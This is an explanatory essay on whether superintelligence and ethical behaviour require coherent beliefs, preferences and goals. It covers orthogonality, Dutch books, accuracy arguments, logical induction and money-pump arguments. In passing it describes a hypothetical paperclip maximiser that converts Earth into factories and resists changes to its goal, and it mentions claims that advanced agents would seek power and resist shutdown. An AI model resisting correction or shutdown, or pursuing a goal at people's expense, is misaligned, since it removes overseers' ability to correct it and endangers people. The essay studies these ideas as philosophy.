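# Do superintelligence and ethical conduct require coherent reasoning?

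## What superintelligence and coherence mean

Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Coherence roughly means that an agent's beliefs, preferences, goals and actions fit together. People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that a superintelligence would have to be coherent, since an agent whose aims conflict wastes effort. A tradition in moral philosophy also connects coherence with ethics, holding that seeking a consistent policy for acting in the world is enough to make an agent ethical.

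If capability required coherence, and coherence led to ethical conduct, a superintelligence would be safe by nature, whatever its builders intended. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sets out this inference and warns that the step from coherence to ethics is highly controversial. If coherence led only to the efficient pursuit of whatever goal the agent had, it would make a superintelligence with a bad goal more dangerous, because conflicting aims would no longer slow it down.

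Sohl-Dickstein (2023) observed that most work on misaligned AI (AI that acts against its makers' intentions) assumes a superintelligence would be coherent. He proposed instead that entities tend to behave less coherently as they become smarter. If he is right, the typical AI disaster would look different from one caused by a coherent superintelligence. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which tests his hypothesis on current models, compares incoherent failures to industrial accidents.

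### Superintelligence and its forms

Bostrom has defined superintelligence in more than one way. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines it as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at almost everything, from scientific creativity to wisdom and social skills. His better-known definition, from the book *Superintelligence* (2014), is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

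Both definitions set a level of performance but don't specify what kind of system must reach it. The 2003 paper lists a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities. The performance must also be broad, so Bostrom excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good only at chess.

The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Leo and Pablo, the book requires the whole to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains this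 form by comparison with the gap between people and other animals.

The guide illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the example of searching for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times the speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. Over a long enough period the differences matter less, since each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the others.

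The collective form is somewhat at odds with what Bostrom wrote earlier. In 2003 he denied that corporations or the scientific community were superintelligences, partly because they do many things worse than a single person, and partly because they are too loosely integrated to count as "intellects". Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. By 2014 he allowed that a system of many separate minds could qualify if it performed well enough. Including collectives matters for coherence because their members may disagree about the facts and want different things, so it is not obvious whose beliefs and preferences would have to fit together.

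### Intelligence, goals and the paperclip maximiser

"Intelligence" has a narrower sense here than in ordinary speech. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses it to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends, whether or not those ends are worth having.

Bostrom illustrates the point with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but argues that the man could still be an excellent planner, and so highly intelligent in the relevant sense.

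Müller and Cannon, the philosophers whom Häggström answers, do not accept that the word can be defined this narrowly. They argue that ethical reasoning is surely a "domain of interest", so a superintelligence would by definition be better at it than people are. They expect that such an agent would see what was wrong with a destructive goal and drop it. Häggström agrees that it would have this ability, but not that it would change its goal. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and an agent can use a superb understanding of ethics to pursue an aim that has nothing to do with ethics. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. Ethical conduct, unlike ethical knowledge, depends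 on those motivations.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues for the sake of something else. In Petersen's example, a machine mines ore only because it needs raw materials for another goal. Instrumental goals are fairly easy to assess, since the agent can keep the ones that serve its further goal and drop the rest. It can't assess a final goal this way, because there is no further goal to test it against. Petersen doubts, though, that the line between the two is sharp. An agent with a vague final goal must work out what that goal is, which can look as much like choosing an end as finding a means.

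Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry, since Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with each point on the graph representing a possible agent.

The thesis is a claim about what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that every combination is equally likely, or that engineers could easily give a superintelligence a goal they chose. Bostrom also allows for some weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. And an agent may only "have" a set of motivations if the set is functionally integrated with its decision-making. This last constraint is the closest of the three to a requirement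 for coherence, and it is mild.

David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act and that some desire must also be present. If Hume was right, insight alone could not give an agent a new final goal, which supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without holding those beliefs. Someone might also build a powerful system so alien that it had nothing much like human beliefs and desires. A critic of the thesis therefore has to show more than that moral beliefs can motivate.

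The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser from Bostrom's 2003 paper, a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It acts without malice towards people, but they are in the way or made of useful material, and nothing in its goal counts against using them. Bostrom chose paperclips because the goal is arbitrary, and the orthogonality thesis permits a superintelligence to have such a goal. It is hard to find a contradiction in the machine's conduct.

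### Five kinds of coherence

"Coherent" can mean at least five things in this debate, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

| Kind of coherence | What it requires | An example of its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent beliefs | Degrees of belief obey the laws of probability | An agent is 70% sure that it will rain tomorrow and 50% sure that it won't |
| Coherent preferences | Preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so that one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility | An agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea |
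| Stability of goals over time | The agent keeps the same final goals from one day to the next | A patient books a painful operation for Tuesday to save money, and on Tuesday cares only about avoiding the pain |
| Coherence reasoning | The agent adjusts its beliefs and goals to one another until they fit together best, and treats none as beyond revision | An agent's goal both demands and prohibits very small paperclips, and the agent does nothing to reconcile the two |
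| Consistency of behaviour between attempts | The agent does much the same thing each time it faces the same task | A model answers one multiple-choice question with B, then D, then A |

Expected utility, in the second row, is the total value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The fourth row describes something an agent does, while the other rows describe what an agent is like. The tiny paperclips example comes from Petersen, whose agent has to find a tiebreaker before it can act on such a goal.

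An agent can have coherent beliefs without coherent preferences, or the reverse. A bookmaker may quote odds that imply probabilities totalling 100% on every race, yet prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. A gambler may rank every sum of money consistently but give the runners in a race chances that total 130%. Neither kind of coherence guarantees good judgement. Someone can be 95% sure that the moon is made of cheese, and 5% sure that it isn't, without violating the laws of probability.

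Goals can shift even when preferences are consistent at each moment. The patient in the table is Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of Parfit's man. Hortense ranks her options without contradiction when she books the surgery, and again when she cancels it on Tuesday. Her preferences conflict only across the two days. Petersen says that Hortense looks like someone who changes her final goals twice a week, while Bostrom says that Parfit's original man could have faultless instrumental rationality. They disagree partly because they are looking at different kinds of coherence, Bostrom at how well the man plans for the goals he has and Petersen at whether the goals last.

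Stable goals and coherence reasoning can conflict. The paperclip maximiser has a perfectly stable goal and an instrumental reason to keep it stable (Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity"), but it does not treat that goal as open to revision. Ebenezer Scrooge, by contrast, is Petersen's example of someone who comes to value warm cheer over cold cash and is better for it. If Scrooge changed by bringing his values into line with the rest of what he had come to believe, then his coherence reasoning succeeded and his final goals were unstable.

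Consistency between attempts is the kind that researchers can most easily measure in current models, and it is also the furthest from what philosophers usually mean by coherence. *The Hot Mess of AI* splits a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance is the tendency to give different answers on different attempts. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores zero, and a model whose error comes entirely from variance scores one.

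A forum critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a rock, or a broken model that gives the same output whatever the input, would count as extremely coherent by this definition. The objection is fair if anyone takes the measure to show that a system is pursuing a goal. The measure still works for repeatability, but it captures nothing else. The tea drinker in the table could choose tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea every day for a year, and would be perfectly consistent between attempts despite having incoherent preferences. Conversely, an agent that is indifferent between two routes home might toss a coin each evening, so its behaviour would vary from day to day without any fault in its preferences.

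### Necessity and sufficiency

Coherence is necessary for something if the thing cannot exist without it, and sufficient if having coherence guarantees the thing. Good eyesight, for example, is necessary for safe driving but not sufficient, since plenty of people with good eyesight drive badly. Coherence could be necessary for superintelligence, sufficient for it, necessary for ethical conduct, or sufficient for ethical conduct. Each of these four claims needs a separate argument.

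1. There can be no superintelligence without coherence.
2. There can be no ethical conduct without coherence.
3. Coherence is sufficient for ethical conduct.
4. Coherence reasoning is sufficient for ethical conduct in an agent that also holds certain beliefs, which any superintelligence would hold.

Petersen traces the third claim, a strong one, to Immanuel Kant and, in recent philosophy, to Christine Korsgaard. The fourth is Petersen's own and is more modest, since it relies partly on the beliefs. Hardly anyone would defend a fifth claim, that coherence is sufficient for superintelligence, because an agent with only three beliefs and two preferences could be perfectly coherent.

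Even if the first two claims are both true, they give us no reason to expect a superintelligence to be ethical. Safe driving and getaway driving both require good eyesight, but we cannot infer from this whether getaway drivers are safe. For a superintelligence to be ethical by nature, the first claim must be true, along with either the third or the fourth.

The claims also have to be about the same kind of coherence. Suppose a superintelligence needs coherent preferences, but coherence reasoning leads to ethics. Then a superintelligence could have the coherent preferences it needs, never question its final goal, and go on making paperclips. So the first claim is five claims, one for each row of the table, and an argument that establishes it for beliefs may not establish it for preferences or goals.

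## Must a capable agent have coherent beliefs?

Philosophers have two main arguments that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. According to the Dutch book argument, an agent that breaks the laws will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. According to the accuracy argument, such an agent could have held different beliefs that were certain to be closer to the truth. Both arguments rest on sound theorems, but it is less clear what the theorems imply about a superintelligence, which might never be offered such bets and might be unable to obey the laws.

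A degree of belief, or *credence*, is a number between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). The laws are short:

1. No credence is below 0.
2. Every logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has a credence of 1.
3. If two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their separate credences.

Other familiar rules follow from these. Tomorrow it will either rain or not, but not both, so an agent's credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1. And if one claim implies another, the agent can't be more confident of the first than of the second. For example, it can't be more confident of rain on Tuesday than of rain this week.

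### The Dutch book

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. It values a ticket at its credence multiplied by the prize, so it will pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains, and £50 for a ticket worth £100 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects £110. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets £100 back and loses £10 whatever the weather.

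If the agent's credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets instead of selling them. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.5 would sell the pair for £90 and then have to pay out £100. If the credences were 0.6 and 0.4, the bookmaker could not guarantee a profit, because the pair would cost £100 and pay out £100.

Frank Ramsey mentioned this danger of a guaranteed loss only in passing, in "Truth and Probability". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, his remark led to a long debate about what he meant to show and whether anyone can make the argument cogent. One difficulty is that the argument connects beliefs to preferences, which, as Christensen noted in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (2001), don't clearly belong to the study of belief. An agent that hated gambling might be 60% sure of rain and still refuse to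 pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if it rains. Using stakes the agent cares about removes some of the difficulty. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser doesn't value money in itself, but it would mind a certain loss of ten paperclips.

### The accuracy argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that doesn't involve bets. It needs a measure of how far credences are from the truth, and a common choice is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps:

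$$\text{Brier score} = (c_{\text{rain}} - t_{\text{rain}})^2 + (c_{\text{dry}} - t_{\text{dry}})^2$$

Here *c* is the agent's credence in a claim, and *t* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is zero. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain score 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 if it rains, and 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 if it stays dry. If the agent lowers each credence by 0.05, so that they add up to 1, its scores fall to 0.405 and 0.605, which makes it more accurate in either case without learning anything about the weather.

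The reason is geometric. The agent's two credences are the coordinates of a point on a graph. The pairs that add up to 1 form a straight line from (1, 0), the truth if it rains, to (0, 1), the truth if it doesn't. The agent's point is off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (0.55, 0.45). By Pythagoras' theorem, an agent that moves there gets closer to both ends. An agent already on the line can't get closer to one end without moving away from the other.

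Joyce proved a general version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* summarises. He listed conditions that a measure of inaccuracy should meet, then showed that, on any measure that meets them, for every incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is less inaccurate in every possible state of the world.

If we added up the gaps without squaring them, the agent would gain nothing by becoming coherent, because 0.6 and 0.5 would score 0.9 in the rain and 1.1 in dry weather, and so would 0.55 and 0.45. But this measure encourages exaggeration. Someone who was 60% sure of rain and 40% sure of no rain would expect to score 0.96 by keeping those credences and 0.8, which is better, by becoming certain of rain. Philosophers now mostly use *strictly proper* measures, such as the Brier score, on which anyone with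 coherent credences expects to do best by keeping them.

A similar argument applies to agents that believe claims outright, without assigning them probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, a true belief earns R points and a false one loses W points, where W is larger than R. An agent that believes two claims that can't both be true scores at most R − W, which is less than the zero it would score by suspending judgement on both.

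### From the theorems to a capable agent

Neither theorem mentions capability. To conclude that a capable agent will have coherent beliefs, we need three premises:

1. An agent with incoherent beliefs is open to a sure loss, of money or of accuracy.
2. The loss is big enough to hold the agent back.
3. The agent can find the incoherence and repair it for less than the loss would cost.

The theorems support only the first. The usual objection to the Dutch book is that an agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 might never be offered the bets. Even if it were, it could add £60 to £50, see that the two tickets cost more than they can pay out, and refuse the second without changing its beliefs.

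Defenders of the argument reply that everyday decisions are bets too. The organiser of a village fete might pay £60 for insurance that pays £100 if it rains, and £50 for ice cream that she can sell for £100 only if it doesn't. She then loses £10 whatever the weather, without anyone trying to cheat her. I think the reply is right, but the size of the loss then depends on circumstances. An organiser who is 95% sure of sunshine on a day when it pours could easily lose more than £10, even if her credences are coherent.

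The accuracy argument needs no bookmaker, since the agent's beliefs are further from the truth than they need be whether or not anyone exploits them. But the theorem guarantees only that *some* coherent rival does better. Other coherent credences may do worse, and some are wildly wrong:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Coherent? | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | No | 0.41 | 0.61 |
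| 0.55 and 0.45 | Yes | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.5455 and 0.4545 | Yes | 0.413 | 0.595 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | Yes | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The third row shows the result of a natural repair, scaling both credences down in proportion until they add up to 1. If it rains, this repair makes the agent's score slightly worse. Only coherent credences in rain between about 0.547 and 0.552 beat the original pair whether or not it rains. The forecaster in the last row is perfectly coherent, but if it rains, its score is about four times worse than the incoherent agent's. So an agent with good evidence and slightly incoherent beliefs can easily predict better than a coherent agent with bad evidence.

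### Knowing every logical truth

The third premise, that the agent can repair its beliefs with reasonable effort, has bigger problems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Most of us have no idea whether this is true, but we could find out just by calculating, which we couldn't do for a coin tossed out of sight.

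Suppose the digit is a 7. Then that is a mathematical truth, so every claim implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent agent is at least as confident of a claim as it is of anything that implies the claim, so it must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the agent must be just as sure of that. Either way, it can't have a credence of one in ten that the digit is a 7, which is the sensible credence for anyone who hasn't done the calculation.

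Philosophers call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. It affects the theory of knowledge as well as probability. If knowledge extended to everything that follows from what we know, anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would also know that there are infinitely many primes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, one common response is that the theory describes what an agent could know in principle. That may defend the theory, but it doesn't help show that an actual agent will have coherent beliefs.

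### The cost of checking

An agent might aim only to keep its existing beliefs from contradicting each other, which is a more modest goal than omniscience but still harder than it sounds.

The simplest method is a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the basic claims in the beliefs. Suppose someone believes that it is raining, that the match is on, and that if it is raining the match is off. These beliefs involve two basic claims, that it is raining and that the match is on, so the table has four lines. No line makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent.

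Each additional basic claim doubles the length of the table. A table for 100 basic claims has $2^{100}$ lines, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A computer that checked a trillion lines a second would need about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would need about 40,000 years, but adding twenty more basic claims would bring the time back to about 40 billion years.

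Cleverer methods are often fast in practice, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case. Checking consistency is the same problem as SAT, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Computer scientists strongly suspect, but have not proved, that such problems have no efficient general solution. The problem is harder in first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some". Deciding which of its sentences are logical truths is as hard as deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case, however fast it runs.

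Checking credences for coherence is at least as hard as checking plain beliefs for consistency. If an agent has a credence of 1 in each of a hundred claims, its credences are coherent only if all hundred can be true together.

A bookmaker can also struggle to find incoherence in an agent's beliefs, as a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* points out. Suppose an agent sells three tickets for £1 each, and each ticket pays £4 if its own complicated claim is true. Anyone who buys all three makes a profit if at least one claim is true, so the seller is certain to lose if the claims can't all be false. With enough tickets, working out whether they can all be false becomes as hard as checking consistency. An agent's beliefs could therefore be incoherent in a way that nobody can exploit, because nobody can find the incoherence.

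The philosopher Christopher Cherniak responded to difficulties like these with a theory of minimal rationality, which Cherniak (1983) contrasts with ideal rationality. A minimally rational agent makes only some of the inferences that follow from its beliefs, and it may use rules of thumb that sometimes give the wrong answer. *The Universality of Logic* argues that this leniency has a limit, because every rational creature must have certain logical abilities. Even if that is right, a creature with those abilities could still be far from fully coherent.

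People seem to get by with partial consistency. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo (2025) asked 500 American adults sets of three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. In that order, people answered the first question before they had the relevant facts in mind, and 20.5% gave inconsistent answers across the sets. In the reverse order, only 8% did. People who had been inconsistent were more likely to change an answer when they saw all three together, and most changes were towards consistency. Sommer and Lombrozo conclude that people make their beliefs consistent when they think of them at the same time, not by checking everything they believe. But many consistent answers were wrong, and even in the reverse order only 39% of people gave answers that were both consistent and correct.

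### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard that a computer can meet. They treat credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A credence of 0.5 means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents that day. The reasoner revises its prices as a slow theorem prover proves more sentences.

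The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it over time. A strategy is efficient if a computer can carry it out in polynomial time, which keeps the amount of computation from growing too fast as the problem gets larger. Under the Dutch book argument, credences are irrational if they permit a sure loss, however hard it would be to find the bets. A reasoner can still be a logical inductor if its losses are limited, or if the bets that would exploit it are too hard to find.

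Suppose a program might output 0 or 1 but can't output both, and a reasoner values a share in each possibility at 90 cents, where a share pays one dollar if its possibility is true. A trader can sell the reasoner one share of each for $1.80 and never owe more than one dollar. If the reasoner makes the same mistake with one program after another, the trader's profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to avoid the mistake, and it can do so before it has run the programs. For the same reason, it learns to give a credence of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7, provided that the digits there are hard to predict.

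Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors are possible by constructing one. Their algorithm simulates a growing group of traders, limits how much each can lose, and sets prices each day so that the group as a whole can make almost no profit.

Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so it isn't obvious what a share in one of them is worth. If shares paid out only on proof, their prices would measure the chance of a proof instead of the chance that the sentence is true. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how to value a trader's shares using "propositionally consistent worlds", which are ways of labelling sentences true or false that don't contradict basic logic or the theorems proved so far. An unprovable sentence can then have a credence above zero, and the credences in a sentence and its negation can still add up to 1. A computer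 can check these worlds because it only has to consider the sentences the trader has bet on.

The guarantees mostly concern the long run. A logical inductor's credences become fully coherent only as its computing time approaches infinity, so at any finite time they may still be incoherent. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm wastes resources, gives poor guarantees about how fast it improves, and doesn't select which questions to work on. They call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

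### What a bounded superintelligence could satisfy

A superintelligence would have limited time and memory, and it would outperform us in mathematics, among other domains. It could not be certain of every mathematical truth it could state, so its beliefs could not be fully coherent. If superintelligence required strictly coherent beliefs, no physical system could be superintelligent.

A superintelligence could still be exactly coherent about small, well-defined questions. For example, a forecaster with ten possible outcomes can easily make ten credences add up to 1. Like people, a superintelligence could repair contradictions when it noticed them, but it could consider far more of its beliefs at once. It could probably also avoid repeated losses to opponents with much less computing power, although a faster rival might find a Dutch book it had missed.

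How far the agent went beyond this would depend on whether the benefit justified the computing. If a search for a hidden contradiction would take a year of computing and save £10, a good planner would not run it.

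## Must a capable agent have coherent preferences?

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Some writers on AI risk argue that any sufficiently advanced agent will satisfy the axioms, because one that doesn't will throw away things it values. This argument works well against circular preferences, but much less well against an agent that, for some pairs of options, neither prefers one nor values them equally. No utility function can represent that agent's preferences.

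### The four axioms

The axioms concern *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 60% chance of a weekend in Rome and a 40% chance of staying at home. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

The notation X ≽ Y means that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, the agent is indifferent. If only X ≽ Y holds, the agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. The lottery *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.

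| Axiom | What it requires | An example of its failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X | Someone can't rank a career in law against one in music, and a slightly higher salary in either doesn't help |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* between 0 and 1 | Someone prefers a trip to Brighton to a concert, but prefers a 10% chance of the concert to a 10% chance of the trip |
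| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse | Someone would like an extra pound but won't accept any risk of death to get it, however small |

### What the theorem proves

According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome *o* a number *u(o)*, its *utility*, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

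$$X \succcurlyeq Y \iff \sum_o p_X(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_o p_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

Suppose an agent prefers Rome to Brighton, and Brighton to staying at home. We can assign Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. Continuity and the other axioms imply that the agent is indifferent between Brighton for certain and some gamble between Rome and home. If that gamble has a 60% chance of Rome, Brighton's utility is 0.6.

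The agent might next be offered an even chance of Brighton or home. The axioms, particularly independence, let us replace Brighton with the equally good 60% chance of Rome, which leaves a 30% chance of Rome overall. The agent will prefer this lottery to a 25% chance of Rome, but not to a 35% chance. Every lottery over the three outcomes reduces in the same way to some chance of Rome, which is its expected utility.

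The agent doesn't have to do this arithmetic. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, distinguishes the claim that an AI system will calculate expected utilities from the weaker claim that it will act as if it did. The theorem supports only the weaker claim, and only for agents that satisfy the axioms. The theorem isn't about losses or competence, so it gives no reason to think an agent will do badly if it breaks an axiom.

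### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap an option for one it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and £1, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and £1, and finally A for B and £1. After three trades, each of which the agent wanted to make, it has A again and is £3 poorer.

This simple pump works only if the agent considers each offer without looking ahead. Suppose the agent knows that there will be three offers and that the trading will stop if it refuses one. It can then reason backwards from the third offer, where it would pay for A. If it accepted the second offer, it would therefore end up with A and £3 less, whereas if it refused, it would keep C and have paid only £1. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse. The agent therefore accepts the first offer, expecting to pay £1 and keep C, which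 it prefers to what it had. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) contains more elaborate arguments meant to work on agents that know every trade in advance.

A similar trick works on someone whose preferences violate independence. The person in the table prefers Brighton to the concert but prefers a 10% chance of the concert to a 10% chance of Brighton. She has a raffle ticket with a 10% chance of winning the trip to Brighton, and she pays £1 to swap it for a ticket with the same chance of winning the concert. If the new ticket loses, she is £1 down. If it wins, she pays another £1 to swap the concert for Brighton. Either way, she would have done better to keep her first ticket.

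### The coherence argument

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out to derive expected utility theory from the avoidance of such vulnerabilities, without assuming its axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk, developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where he argued that a family of theorems all point to the conclusion that we can view an agent as maximising expected utility if it doesn't defeat its own aims.

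The argument depends on the idea of a *dominated strategy*, which is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, puts the argument like this:

1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
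2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument often also suggest that such agents will seek power and resist being shut down. That claim needs further premises, since the argument doesn't establish what the agents' utility functions will contain.

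Thornley rejects the first premise. He isn't making the familiar objection that the dangerous trades might never come up. He denies that any theorem shows there to be even one possible situation in which every such agent would pursue a dominated strategy. He supports this by going through the theorems that people cite:

| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it doesn't support the premise |
|---|---|---|
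| Von Neumann-Morgenstern | An agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if we can represent it as maximising expected utility | It doesn't concern dominated strategies |
| Savage | A similar result, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't concern dominated strategies |
| Bolker-Jeffrey | Another result of the same type | It doesn't concern dominated strategies |
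| Dutch book | An agent is open to a sure loss if its credences break the laws of probability, or if it updates them by the wrong rule | It constrains beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| Complete class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero | It assumes completeness and transitivity |

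The complete class theorem comes closest because it deals with dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents that already satisfy two of the axioms. Omohundro's derivation has a similar problem. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so mistook the absence of circular preferences for transitivity. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but does not rank tea against water, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

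Several readers complained about the title of Thornley's post, saying that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is obviously a theorem about coherence. One said that by the same reasoning there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because those theorems have assumptions too. Thornley answered that people can use the term as they like, but they still won't find a theorem that proves the first premise. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't defend the argument. A better defense would be to show that every advanced agent will have complete preferences.

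### Preferential gaps

Thornley points out that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two different ways, and that we can tell them apart by making one option slightly better. Completeness allows only one of the two, since it requires the agent either to prefer one option or to be indifferent. This requirement can seem too obvious to need an argument because the agent has to do something whichever options it faces.

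An agent has no preference between two pots that each contain ten one-dollar bills, but if we add a bill to one pot, it will prefer that pot. The agent is indifferent between the original pots, because any improvement to one breaks the tie. The agent also has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, but it may still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. This is a *preferential gap*, which a single utility function can't describe. If the egg and the album had equal utility, the egg with a dollar would have more utility than the album, and the agent would prefer it.

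In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) think that gaps like this are everywhere in ordinary life and that decision theory should change to accommodate them. Gaps can also be modelled mathematically. Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that when we drop completeness from a standard list of axioms, a set of expected utilities replaces a single one. In the simplest case, the agent has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. One function ranks the egg well above the album and another ranks the album well above the egg, so an extra dollar isn't enough to make them agree.

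### A money pump for gaps

In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps. Suppose the agent has the egg (A), and a trader offers to swap it for the album (B). The agent knows in advance that if it accepts, the trader will offer the egg back for the album and a dollar, which would leave the agent with the egg and a dollar less (A−).

| First choice | Second choice | Result |
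|---|---|---|
| Keep the egg | None | The egg (A) |
| Swap the egg for the album | Keep the album | The album (B) |
| Swap the egg for the album | Swap back and pay a dollar | The egg, minus a dollar (A−) |

The agent prefers A to A−, but it has a gap between B and each of them, so its preferences permit both swaps. If it makes both, it ends up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

But it doesn't have to make both. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it won't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. This doesn't go against any of its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

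Could the policy ever require the agent to act against its preferences? Thornley proves that it couldn't, on three assumptions:

1. The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
2. The agent knows in advance which trades it will face.
3. The agent can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen that turning down A could lead only to something worse, and would have taken A. So the conflict can't arise.

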